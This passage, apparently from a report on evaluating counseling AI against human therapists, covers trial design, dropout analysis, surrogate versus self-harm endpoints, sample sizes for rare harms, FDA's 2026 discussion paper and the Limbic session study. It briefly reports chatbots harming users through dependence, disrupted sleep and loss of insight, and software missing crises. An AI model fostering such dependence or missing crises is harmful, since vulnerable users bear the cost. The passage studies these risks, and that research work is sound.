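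Adding patients without adding therapists narrows the interval only up to a point. Under the same assumptions, even if eight therapists each treated an unlimited number of patients, the interval would still extend about 0.85 points either way. A trial with a strict margin therefore needs many therapists as well as many patients.

Outcomes within a therapy group may also be correlated, because the students share a psychologist and influence one another. The Kai companion paper adjusts its main analysis for age and gender but does not mention therapy groups. With groups of 20 and a within-group correlation (ρ) of 0.05, the interval for anxiety would widen from about 0.5 to 0.6 points either way, which would not change the conclusion. For depression, the end of the interval least favorable to Kai would move from just in its favor to about 0.1 points against it.

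The AI group has no variation between therapists, because everyone in it talks to the same system. This makes the software's average easier to estimate, but the estimate applies to one version of one product. A trial with many human therapists, by contrast, can support conclusions about therapists in general.

### Unequal time

People can spend about as much time with a therapist as with software, even though software is available at any hour and a therapist is usually available once a week. Kai's users averaged 82 minutes a week, or about 16 hours over the twelve weeks if that average held throughout. The group therapy students attended an average of 10.3 sessions, or just over 15 hours. But they shared a psychologist with about 19 others, while Kai adapted to each user and could respond in the middle of the night. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that access and personalization may explain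 part of the difference between the groups.

Investigators could limit the AI to an hour a week to equalize treatment time. That would test whether an hour with software helps as much as an hour with a therapist, but it would also remove an advantage that patients would have in practice and that a payer choosing between the two treatments would want to keep. Unequal time therefore seems acceptable in a trial of parity, provided that the therapists' patients get a full course of treatment. If local services normally offer twelve sessions and the trial offers six, the company has not compared its product with standard care.

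Students who sent Kai more messages improved more, but nobody randomized the number of messages, so sending more may not have caused the greater improvement. Students who were getting better may have found it easier to keep writing, and those Kai didn't help may have given up.

### What patients expect

Nearly all of the patients in these trials knew whether they were getting treatment, most knew whether it came from a person, and all of them rated their own symptoms. Hope can improve such ratings and disappointment can worsen them, so the bias could favor either the AI or the human therapist. Most volunteers in Kuta and colleagues' trial viewed AI favorably, and those keener on AI were more likely to complete the final survey. But 74% of the people Hlynsson and colleagues screened found the treatment more credible when they imagined that a human would write the feedback.

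Hlynsson and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the feedback's actual source from the effect of what people believed its source was. They told about half of the people in each feedback condition the truth about the source and misled the rest, all of whom had agreed beforehand that this might happen. Belief about the source had no detectable effect on symptoms. People who thought the feedback came from AI ended 0.73 points better than those who thought it came from a human, but the interval ran from 5.52 points better to 4.06 points worse, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

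The deception also worked only partly. At the end, participants rated the source of their feedback from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Those who had received AI feedback labeled as human gave an average rating of 35, which leans toward AI.

Huang and colleagues told participants that they were talking to AI even when a peer counselor was delivering the therapy. This makes expectations more equal, but it changes the human treatment. If part of the benefit of therapy comes from knowing that another person is listening, participants who think they are talking to AI miss that part. Such a trial tests whether the AI's words are as good as a human's. With 30 people per group, the test would be imprecise because the confidence interval would extend half a standard deviation either way.

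To find out whether patients do as well with an AI as with a therapist, investigators should tell them which one they have, because patients outside the trial will know. Investigators can reduce bias by adding interviews by assessors who do not know each patient's treatment. Palmer and colleagues recommend that a future randomized trial include clinicians' ratings. It would also help to measure patients' expectations before treatment and to recruit people willing to accept either treatment rather than enthusiasts for one.

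### Dropout and the choice of whom to count

Trials of mental health software lose many participants, and the results can depend on how investigators account for those who leave. An intention-to-treat analysis includes everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the treatment, while a per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the study plan closely enough.

In a trial that aims to show that one treatment is better than another, intention-to-treat analysis is the cautious choice. People who never use their assigned treatment make the two groups more alike, which makes a real difference harder to find. In a noninferiority trial, the same dilution can help the company. Suppose people who use an AI end up 3 points worse off than people who stay in therapy, but half of each group quits in the first week, and those who quit recover equally in both groups. The average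 difference across everyone is then 1.5 points. With a margin of 2 points, the AI would pass a large enough trial despite being 3 points worse for the people who use it.

Per-protocol analysis avoids this dilution but loses the benefit of randomization. The people who persist with an app may be those it suits, and they may differ from the people who persist with a therapist. Neither analysis is always stricter, so a convincing claim should hold up in both.

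In the ieso study, the program did better in the per-protocol analysis than in the analysis that counted everyone. People who left early had improved less, and Palmer and colleagues used their last available scores, which lowered the program's average. As a result, the program passed the comparison with typed therapy only in the per-protocol analysis.

The groups in the per-protocol analysis were not quite comparable either. To be included, the program's users had to complete three of its six modules, start the fourth and answer the final questionnaires. Face-to-face patients needed only two sessions, because their records did not show who had completed treatment. The analysis thus compared people who had persisted with the program with a group that may have included early dropouts from therapy. The intention-to-treat comparison may instead have favored typed therapy. It counted all 299 people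 enrolled in the program, including 15 who never completed its first questionnaire, but counted typed-therapy patients only if they had entered treatment and had at least two scores.

Participants who switch to a human therapist can also distort the result. About 30% of ieso's participants came from its therapy referrals and could leave the program for a human therapist at any time. If investigators measure those who switched at the end of the trial, they credit the AI with improvement that the therapist produced. Using the last score before withdrawal avoids this, but it assumes that these participants' symptoms would otherwise have stayed the same.

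No analysis can fully replace missing scores. In Hlynsson and colleagues' trial, 48 of the 88 people in each feedback group provided a final score. The Kai companion paper lists as many students after twelve weeks as at the start, although only 61% of Kai's users were still active by then. The students earned course credit, so all of them may have answered the questionnaires, but the main text does not mention how the investigators handled any missing answers.

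A useful check is to calculate how much worse the missing people would have to be doing than the analysis assumed to overturn the result. Suppose the upper end of the interval for the difference is 1.6 points and the margin is 2. If a quarter of the AI group has no final score, the trial fails once those people are about 1.6 points worse than assumed. People often abandon a treatment because it isn't helping, so a shortfall of that size is plausible. If they would have to be 10 points worse, the result is much safer.

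### The care people would otherwise get

Some supporters of AI therapy think therapists are the wrong comparator, because most people who now go without treatment would not see a therapist if they didn't use an AI. Jacobson notes that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Palmer and colleagues cite an estimate that only one in four people worldwide who need mental health treatment receive it.

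This is a good argument for testing AI against whatever those people now get, and software can fail that test. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial in which patients on an NHS waiting list for therapy either received the chatbot Wysa or just waited. After twelve weeks, depression scores had changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 people took part and 30 of them dropped out, so the trial may have missed a benefit. But it doesn't support the idea that software is bound to be better than waiting.

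The help people would get without these products is also changing. Kuta and colleagues told their control group not to use chatbots for psychological help, which was necessary for a clean comparison. Outside a trial, many of those people would use ChatGPT. A company that claims to serve people without access to therapy may therefore need to show that its product is better than a free general chatbot, which ChatMind failed to show.

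A claim of parity still needs a trial against therapists, because people who have a therapist would otherwise get therapy. Such a trial need not take as long as critics of requiring trials suggest. Hlynsson and colleagues published 14 months after they began recruiting, and the Kai results appeared about a year after that trial began. A comparison with individual therapists would take longer, especially with the six to twelve months of follow-up that Kabrel wants, and it would need dozens of therapists. Kai's investigators have already recruited nearly 1,000 students and registered a design with individual counseling and a waiting list, so the remaining obstacles are probably money and therapists' time more than the speed of research.

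## Symptom scores or serious harm as the endpoint

Nearly all the trials described so far measured success by asking patients to rate their own symptoms. Such a rating may be the outcome that matters, or a surrogate endpoint that investigators use instead because it is quicker or easier to observe. A hard endpoint is an event that matters in itself and leaves little room for judgment, such as a suicide attempt, a hospital admission or a death.

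### What the questionnaires stand for

If a company claims only that its patients feel less depressed, the PHQ-9 measures that benefit almost directly and is hardly a surrogate. Its questions cover low mood, lost interest, poor sleep, tiredness and similar problems, and most patients want relief from these. Few people with moderate depression will ever attempt suicide, so a treatment that only lifted their mood would still be worth having. Researchers also judge human therapists mainly by symptom scores, so there needs to be a reason to require software to prove more than therapists have.

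The score becomes a surrogate when someone uses it to support a wider claim. A PHQ-9 score at week eight describes the patient's previous two weeks. It is indirect evidence that she will be well next year, that she can hold down a job, or that she is less likely to harm herself. The GAD-7 has the same limits. A socially anxious student who drops every class with a seminar may worry less and score better, although his life has become more restricted.

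Two treatments can also rank differently on symptoms than on functioning. In the ieso study, typed therapy reduced anxiety more than the software program did when the analysis included everyone. But on the scale Palmer and colleagues used to measure difficulty with work and social life, the program's users improved by 4.7 points and the typed-therapy patients by 3.9. The program's users started with more difficulty and so had more room to improve, which may explain the reversal.

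### Relapse and dependence

Suppose 60 of every 100 patients have recovered after twelve weeks, whether they used an AI or saw a therapist. If 20% of the recovered therapy patients and 40% of the recovered AI patients relapse within a year, 48 of every 100 therapy patients are still well, compared with 36 of every 100 AI patients. A trial that ended at twelve weeks would not have detected this difference.

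For this reason, Kabrel wants trials to record time to relapse and long-term functioning. The ieso study found no change in anxiety scores during its one-month follow-up after treatment, but Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that measuring recurrence would take a longer search of health records.

Investigators can count, among everyone randomized, the patients who recovered and were still well a year later. They should not simply compare relapse rates among those who recovered. The AI may have helped only the mildest cases, who relapse less anyway, so the recovered patients in the two groups may differ even though the trial was randomized. If 45% of therapy patients recover and stay well for the year, a large but feasible trial with about 520 people per group has 90% power to rule out a shortfall of ten percentage points.

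Dependence on the chatbot is harder to measure. The viewpoint *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes harm that builds over days or weeks through compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, even when no single message is unsafe. A patient who talks to the chatbot until three in the morning may find it comforting and report less distress. Anthony Becker, the military psychiatrist, told the FDA's committee about patients whose attachment to AI tools had undermined their plans to see more people.

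*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots. Of these, 40.5% involved loss of insight, 15.7% loss of sleep and 13.0% compulsive use. Among respondents who gave the length of use, the median was 12 months, much longer than the treatment in any chatbot trial described in the last section. The reports cannot be used to estimate the rate of harm, because people came forward due to the harm and nobody knows how many similar users were unharmed. Only 18.4% of the reports gave emotional or mental health support as the main reason for using the chatbot.

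The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. If a counseling AI had the same rate, a trial with 300 users would probably include no affected users, while a product with a million weekly users would have about 1,500.

Studies of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, offer some reassurance. In a pilot, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 adults for up to 12 months and found less loneliness and more social interaction. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reports that users became more satisfied with their relationships. But the pilot had no comparison group, and Slingshot AI took part in it. The later study's findings also still need to be tested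 in controlled trials. People who were doing badly may have stopped answering. The pilot's average result also concealed differences between participants. Depression fell by an average of 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, a large effect, yet 57.2% of participants belonged to a group that did not respond.

A trial could test dependence directly by ending access after three months and following patients for another three. Relief that lasts only while patients use a product has some value, and many drugs work that way. But therapy usually ends, so a company that claims parity with therapists should be able to show how its patients do after they stop using its product.

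### When one outcome can stand in for another

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can replace the true outcome. For a depression score and suicide attempts, they would be:

1. The treatment changes the score.
2. The treatment changes the rate of attempts.
3. The score predicts attempts.
4. Among patients with the same score, the treatment makes no further difference to attempts.

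The fourth condition is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is attempts, S is the score and Z is the treatment. It fails if the treatment affects attempts in any way other than through the score. The table gives an invented example with 10,000 patients per group, in which the AI improves PHQ-9 scores more than therapists do.

| | Therapists | AI, if the score captures its whole effect | AI, if it also mishandles some crises |
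| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients ending below 10 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Attempts among them | 30 (0.5%) | 35 (0.5%) | 56 (0.8%) |
| Patients ending at 10 or above | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Attempts among them | 80 (2.0%) | 60 (2.0%) | 69 (2.3%) |
| All attempts | 110 | 95 | 125 |

In the last column, patients with high scores still attempt suicide nearly three times as often as those with low scores. Anyone who checked only whether the score predicts attempts would approve a product that caused 15 more attempts than therapists did.

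In cardiology, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them. When investigators later ran a large trial with deaths as the outcome, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

Statisticians therefore also compare effects across trials. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the outcome. A correlation among individual patients cannot replace this comparison. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H told FDA's committee that, in insurance claims, changes in depression severity are correlated with changes in the total cost of care. That is useful to a payer, but it does not show that a treatment that lowers scores will lower costs, because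 patients who recover may differ in many other ways from those who do not.

Such a plot for the PHQ-9 and suicide attempts would need many trials with hundreds of attempts in each. Even a close fit across trials of drugs and human therapy might not apply to software, which can fail in ways that therapists rarely do. Expert ratings of a session, another candidate surrogate, would have to pass the same tests.

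### A trial that counted self-harm

Gregory Simon and colleagues ran a trial large enough to use self-harm itself as the outcome, published as *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (*JAMA*, 2022). Between 2015 and 2018, they randomized 18,882 adult outpatients to three groups. The patients came from four American health systems that already gave the PHQ-9 routinely, and all had used it to report thoughts of death or self-harm on most days of the previous two weeks.

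All patients could continue their usual care, and one group got nothing more. The second group was offered care management, in which staff regularly assessed suicide risk and encouraged patients to keep up with outpatient treatment. The third was offered an online program that taught four skills from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), a treatment developed for people who repeatedly harm themselves. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), videos demonstrated the skills (mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing and "opposite action"), and coaches sent messages encouraging patients to practice them. Both programs ran for up to a year, mostly through the health systems' messaging portals.

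The investigators then searched health records and state death records covering the 18 months after randomization. They found 540 people with a self-harm event, 45 of whom had died. A hazard ratio of 1.29 in the table means events occurred at a 29% higher rate than under usual care.

| Group | Patients analyzed | Self-harm within 18 months | Hazard ratio (97.5% interval) | Same, for self-harm leading to death or hospital |
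| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 (3.1%) | | |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 (3.3%) | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 (3.9%) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) |

Care management made no detectable difference, while people offered skills training harmed themselves significantly more often. The evidence of harm is credible but not overwhelming, because the lower end of the interval is barely above 1 and the increase was not significant for severe self-harm alone. The increase was also smaller (1.17, interval 0.97 to 1.41) when the investigators added injuries and poisonings that clinicians had not originally coded as self-harm.

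Only 39% of those offered skills training took it up. NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that in both programs the risk was highest among patients who started and stopped within three months, and lowest among those who declined outright. Patients chose whether to continue, so quitting may have been a sign of distress rather than a cause of it. Simon thought the lack of real-time feedback was a weakness, because staff could not know how a patient was receiving their messages.

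The editorial accompanying the trial suggested that the problem may have been how the programs were delivered rather than the therapies behind them. Full DBT has better results, at least in young people. The meta-analysis *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* estimates from three trials that the adolescent version reduced the share who harmed themselves by 12 percentage points.

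SPOT tested videos and coaches' messages, not a counseling AI. Software that replies at once might supply the feedback Simon found lacking, or it might give more people something to try and abandon. SPOT also did not test whether depression scores are a good surrogate, since its main and secondary outcomes were all forms of self-harm. It does undermine the common presumption that gentle content is safe if it comes from an effective therapy and patients keep their usual care. The skills in SPOT met those conditions, yet self-harm rose. An expert who reviewed the four skills beforehand would probably have seen nothing dangerous in them.

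The increase was about eight people per 1,000 offered the program. In a trial with 200 patients per group, that would have meant roughly eight events instead of six, a difference too small to detect.

### How many people it takes to rule out a rare harm

Reports of chatbot trials often mention that no serious harm occurred. If each patient has a probability p of a serious event, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the true rate.

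The ieso study reported no serious adverse events among 299 people, so the true rate could be as high as 1.0% over about nine weeks. That is nearly three times the self-harm rate among SPOT's usual-care patients, who were selected for frequent suicidal thoughts (about 0.36% per nine weeks). A self-harm rate that high is very unlikely in a group that clinicians had screened for risk, but the ieso result cannot rule it out. Kuta and colleagues also reported no safety incidents, but only 44 people used ChatMind, so the upper bound is about 7% over three weeks. Both bounds assume that the investigators would have heard about every event.

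Parity requires a comparison with therapists, which takes far more people. With two equal groups, the number of events needed is

d = 4(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (ln HR)²

where HR is the hazard ratio to rule out. For a one-sided α of 0.025 and 90% power, the numerator is about 42. The table assumes that the AI and the therapists are in truth equally safe.

| Increase to rule out | Events needed | People needed if 1% have an event | People needed if 3.1% do |
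| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 610 | 61,000 | 19,700 |
| 50% | 256 | 25,600 | 8,300 |
| 100% | 88 | 8,800 | 2,800 |

The SPOT trial is a useful check on these figures. Its care management and usual care arms included more than 12,000 suicidal outpatients and had 334 events between them. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.37, so the trial could not rule out a 30% increase in events with care management.

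The 30% limit on the increase in risk is a judgment, like the margin for symptom scores. If 1% of patients attempt suicide under a therapist's care, that limit allows up to three extra attempts per 1,000 patients, and a limit of double the rate allows up to ten. Some patients might reasonably refuse either risk.

A trial of 61,000 people in which half saw a therapist for twelve sessions would take 366,000 hours of therapists' time, so nobody will run it. A company could instead follow SPOT's design and add its AI to usual care for half the patients. That would need no extra therapists. It would show whether offering the AI is safe, but not whether the AI is as safe as a therapist.

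### How trials of counseling AI have recorded harm

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots. None defined what counted as an adverse event, and only two reported formal monitoring. Studies of older software have similar gaps. The review *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* found that only 12 of 37 studies in young people described how they assessed adverse events, and eight reported them as an outcome.

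The number of adverse events recorded depends heavily on how investigators look for them. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomized 540 adults to Limbic's app or a digital workbook and asked about adverse events every week for six weeks. In the app group, 37% reported at least one, compared with 38% in the workbook group, and none was serious. In the ieso study, staff instead logged events that came up in phone calls, reviews and emails. They recorded one migraine and two cases of insomnia among 299 people.

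It is hard to believe that ieso's participants were so much healthier. Weekly questions probably pick up a lot of ordinary misfortune, so McFadyen and colleagues needed the workbook group for comparison. The app and workbook groups had similar rates of events, which suggests that the app caused few of them, although the difference between the groups is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. The study also excluded people who reported being at risk of self-harm.

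Papers can differ on whether the same trial had adverse events. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, the report of the Therabot trial, states in its abstract that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate responses. Olisaeloka and colleagues count inappropriate medical advice from that trial as an adverse event, while *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a report on another chatbot, says the trial had none. Readers need the number of staff interventions however adverse events are counted, because patients who later use the product unsupervised will have nobody to step in.

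In the Wysa trial, investigators looked for harm in patients' notes and found none. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* acknowledges that notes capture only what patients or crisis services report. The team had also planned to collect data on emergency department and crisis helpline use, but approval delays left too little time.

Other studies count safety alerts. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports that 8% of participants triggered an alert and that none needed a call from staff. Alert counts leave out any crisis the software missed. FDA's committee wanted premarket studies to report false-negative rates for safety events, the share of crises that a system fails to recognize. To calculate that share, investigators need a way to find crises that doesn't rely on the system's own alerts.

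Evidence on harm in human therapy is also thin. In a 2018 meta-analysis of depression trials, Cuijpers and colleagues found that a median of about 4% of therapy patients got worse, compared with about 11% of patients in control groups. In a 2016 survey by Crawford and colleagues of more than 14,000 therapy patients in England and Wales, about 5% reported lasting bad effects. If 7% of an AI's patients got worse, the AI might therefore be safer than no treatment but less safe than a therapist. But these figures come from different patients and different questions, so a trial of parity has to measure harm the same way in its own therapy and AI groups.

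### Substitutes for rare events

Since suicide attempts are so rare, investigators might instead count deterioration, which is more common. NHS services treat a change of at least six points on the PHQ-9, or four on the GAD-7, as more than measurement error. If 5% of therapy patients deteriorate by that much, a trial with 400 people per group could rule out a rise to 10%, but ruling out a rise to 7% would take about 2,500 per group. Every trial that uses these questionnaires could report deterioration without collecting more data. But when a patient goes from having no suicidal thoughts to having them nearly every day, their PHQ-9 score rises by only three points from that item, so even this most worrying change may not count as deterioration.

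Researchers can use structured interviews to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts, provided that people answer. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) report on counselors' attempts to reach flagged users of a chatbot called Sona. Counselors began trying an average of about 11 minutes after an alert, but spoke to only 31% of those flagged in the first phase and made contact with 42% in the second. A trial that lost so many of its highest-risk participants could not support much of a conclusion. Interviewers should also contact both trial groups on the same schedule, because a therapist who asks about suicide every week will hear more reports of suicidal thoughts and attempts.

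Suicidal thoughts are themselves a surrogate for suicide attempts. In the meta-analysis of young people, DBT clearly reduced suicidal thoughts. Its estimated effect on attempts was four fewer per 100 patients, but the interval ran from 13 fewer to five more.

Emergency visits are easier to verify but hard to interpret, because they rise when an AI correctly sends people in crisis to a hospital and fall when it talks them out of going. Hospital admissions are somewhat better, since a doctor has to agree that the patient needs to stay.

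A composite endpoint combines several events, such as death, attempted suicide, admission and emergency visits. If 4% of patients have at least one, 610 events require about 15,000 people instead of 61,000. However, a composite made up mostly of common events may barely change when a rare one increases. Suppose attempts rise by 30%, from 1% of patients to 1.3%, while the share of patients with only other events stays at 3%. The composite rises by only 7.5%, and a trial designed to rule out a 30% increase in the composite would still do so about 65% of the time. Investigators who use a composite should report each part separately.

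Linked health records are probably the best of these tools. They allowed Simon and colleagues to follow more than 18,000 people without relying on questionnaires, and they can also show relapse, new prescriptions and admissions. However, they miss suicide attempts that never reach a doctor, and they depend on how clinicians code injuries. A chatbot sold directly to consumers also has no link to its users' records unless they consent.

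### Leaving out high-risk patients

Investigators can also get more events by enrolling people at higher risk, as SPOT did. Chatbot trials have mostly enrolled people at lower risk. The ieso study excluded people with a PHQ-9 score of 16 or more or a significant risk of self-harm, and the Wysa trial excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts. Five of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed excluded people because of suicidal thoughts.

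There are good reasons to exclude the people at highest risk from early trials. Nobody should test unproven software first on the people it could hurt most, and a small research team may be unable to respond to a crisis at night. The Wysa investigators considered dropping their score limits because recruitment was slow and only about one referral in eight was eligible, but they worried that this would put patients at greater risk.

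A trial that excludes people with thoughts of death or self-harm provides little evidence about them, though they will use the product anyway. Of 624 adults who signed up online for Sona, described as a wellness tool, 13% reported at least some such thoughts. In the second phase, which required at least mild symptoms, 20.5% did. Suppose a trial excludes the 15% of likely users who have these thoughts, and that 3% of them would have a serious event, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. Nearly three-quarters of the events would then occur among people the trial left out.

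A company could enroll low-risk patients first and add higher-risk patients in stages, with clinicians on call. SPOT shows that investigators can randomize suicidal outpatients when everyone keeps their usual care. If the company never reaches the later stages, the product's label should exclude the patients its trials excluded, and the company needs a reliable way to identify them.

### Which endpoints would satisfy the four views

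The views would probably accept different combinations, judging by their supporters' arguments.

| View | Endpoints it could accept |
| --- | --- |
| Trial view | Symptoms, functioning and lasting recovery after 6 to 12 months, compared with therapists, with deterioration and serious events counted the same way in both groups |
| Competence view | The share of crises missed during supervised practice, with symptom scores as a check that patients are improving |
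| Monitoring view | Symptom scores before release, then self-harm, admissions and deaths in the linked records of tens of thousands of users |
| Human-responsibility view | Any of these as evidence that software helps under a clinician's care, but none as grounds for letting it work alone |

A trial modeled on SPOT could resolve much of the disagreement about endpoints. Once smaller supervised studies had found no obvious danger, health systems would randomize about 20,000 outpatients with suicidal thoughts to usual care alone or usual care plus a counseling AI. They would identify self-harm events from their records and use routine PHQ-9 scores to track whether symptoms improved. A parallel trial of about 1,300 people could compare the AI with therapists on symptoms, functioning and lasting recovery after a year.

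If scores improved and the trial ruled out a 30% increase in self-harm, regulators would have some basis for relying on scores when they judge similar products. If scores improved while self-harm rose, they could no longer treat a good PHQ-9 result as evidence of safety. Either result would add only one point to the plot of effects across trials, so regulators would need several such trials, with different products, before relying on scores alone.

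## Whether judged skill in conversation predicts patient benefit

Experts can rate a few hundred therapy transcripts in a few weeks, which is much faster than following thousands of patients for a year. If high ratings reliably predicted patient improvement, regulators could accept ratings in place of many trials. The competence view depends on this link, and FDA raised a version of the idea in August 2026.

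### FDA's idea of a competency assessment

FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI devices on August 18 and took comments until October 19, under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. FDA describes the paper as neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. That guidance could take a while, because FDA issued an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

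The FDA's discussion paper rates each function of a device by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, to steering the user toward a particular action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such devices for FDA review, lists some of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. Functions that patients use themselves may rank higher because patients cannot check the output.

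A counseling AI is hard to place on this grid. In FDA's examples, the harm comes from acting on a wrong answer, but in therapy the conversation itself can help or hurt, even if the patient never acts on it. The software's position on the grid can also shift during a session. A chat that begins with general facts about sleep may end with advice to stop a medication, so FDA would assess long conversations by how they realistically unfold. Covington notes that FDA has not specified how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions correspond to the three legal classes of device. A company can guess that its counseling AI ranks fairly high, but it can't tell what trial it would have to run as a result.

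Evaluation before sale would have two stages. In the first, called benchmarking, testers would run the product through a large number of standardized cases outside patient care. They would test it in the form users would see, because the foundation model alone may behave differently. Innolitics lists ten elements, and FDA would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

| Element | What the tests would look for |
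| --- | --- |
| Recognizing danger and escalating | How soon the device escalates, and whether it does so too rarely or too often |
| Staying within scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation draws it outside its role, and whether it refuses too much |
| Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence where the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions |
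| Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, and no hasty conclusions |
| Calculation | Correct doses and units |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy and freedom from coercive language |
| Reliability | Similar results when testers repeat or reword the input |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic conduct | For software that carries out tasks, human checks before irreversible steps |

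The top two rows matter a great deal for a counseling AI, while calculation hardly matters. But every element concerns the device's behavior, and none measures whether a patient is less depressed two months later. A correct answer may be most of the benefit of software that answers medical questions, but a good reply in therapy is much weaker evidence that the patient will recover.

FDA acknowledges that benchmarking may not establish how a device performs in real use. The second stage, clinical confirmation, would use one or more of five methods, listed here from the least to the most rigorous:

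1. Retrospective evaluation, in which the device responds to stored inputs from real patients.
2. Shadow deployment, the "shadow mode" that the Chamber of Commerce asked about.
3. Standardized patients, in which trained actors talk to it.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge its work on real cases, sometimes without knowing whose work it is.
5. A prospective study, in which investigators follow people who use the device, sometimes in a randomized trial.

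Only a prospective study is sure to show whether a counseling AI's patients improve. In retrospective evaluation and shadow mode, no patient responds to the software, and actors who play patients don't have depression that could improve. FDA suggests that some devices might not need a prospective study, but it does not name counseling AI as one of them. It also concedes that the other designs may be too small to test effectiveness in the traditional sense, and asks how investigators should choose sample sizes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) makes the more basic objection that FDA's paper does not discuss how makers should set the pass marks.

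Where a question has no single correct answer, FDA suggests that the comparator could be either a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or a median clinician in practice. These roughly match the two meanings of "standard of care", which are the care patients ought to get and the care they usually get.

The choice could decide whether a product passes. Suppose each clinician misses 10% of veiled references to suicide, and different clinicians miss different ones at random. A panel of five that decides by majority would miss only about 0.9%. Software that misses 5% would miss half as many as the median clinician but nearly six times as many as the panel. In practice the panel's advantage would be smaller, since some hints are so subtle that most clinicians overlook them. For ordinary therapeutic replies, a panel may not reach a consensus, because a cognitive therapist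 and a psychodynamic therapist would often respond differently to the same sentence.

### The Limbic session trial

The best-known comparison of judged skill comes from Limbic, the company in FDA's TEMPO pilot. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, tested software that Limbic calls its clinical reasoning layer, which works on top of a general language model. In this *Nature Medicine* study, 227 participants each had a live, unscripted session with one of three kinds of counselor:

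- a plain model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3)
- one of the same models with Limbic's layer
- a licensed human therapist who practiced CBT.

Twenty-two expert clinicians then rated the anonymized transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which usually has eleven items scored from 0 to 6, on skills such as setting an agenda, collaborating with the patient and assigning homework.

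Models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than plain models and also outscored the human therapists. The clinicians preferred the models with the layer to the plain models 83% of the time. The layer helped all four models about equally, so the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one of them.

This is good evidence about conduct within a session. Blinding stopped the raters from marking software down for being software, though they may sometimes have recognized its style. The format may also have favored the software, which can produce a full, well-organized paragraph at once. A scale that gives credit for summaries, agendas and homework may reward that fluency. How far the result applies to therapists in general depends on how many took part. For instance, if six therapists held ten sessions each, and differences between therapists accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings,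 the 60 sessions would provide only about as much information as 16 independent ones.

Experts who read the transcripts saw a clear advantage for the software over the human therapists, but the ratings from participants in the conversations were statistically indistinguishable. This does not prove that the two were equal.

A single session is too short to treat depression, so the randomized comparison could not show whether patients recovered. Limbic's recovery figures come from separate data on 8,920 users of its app, some of them NHS patients who were also seeing a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 52% of the users with the most exposure to the reasoning layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

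Nobody randomized that exposure. The layer is most active during structured therapeutic sessions, so high-exposure users were mostly those who did more of the therapy. Suppose that 60% of motivated users and 25% of other users recover regardless of the software they use. If motivated users made up 77% of the high-exposure group and 23% of the other group, the recovery rates would be 52% and 33% even if the layer had no effect. The layer may well improve recovery, but these figures cannot establish that it does.

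### Skill and recovery among human therapists

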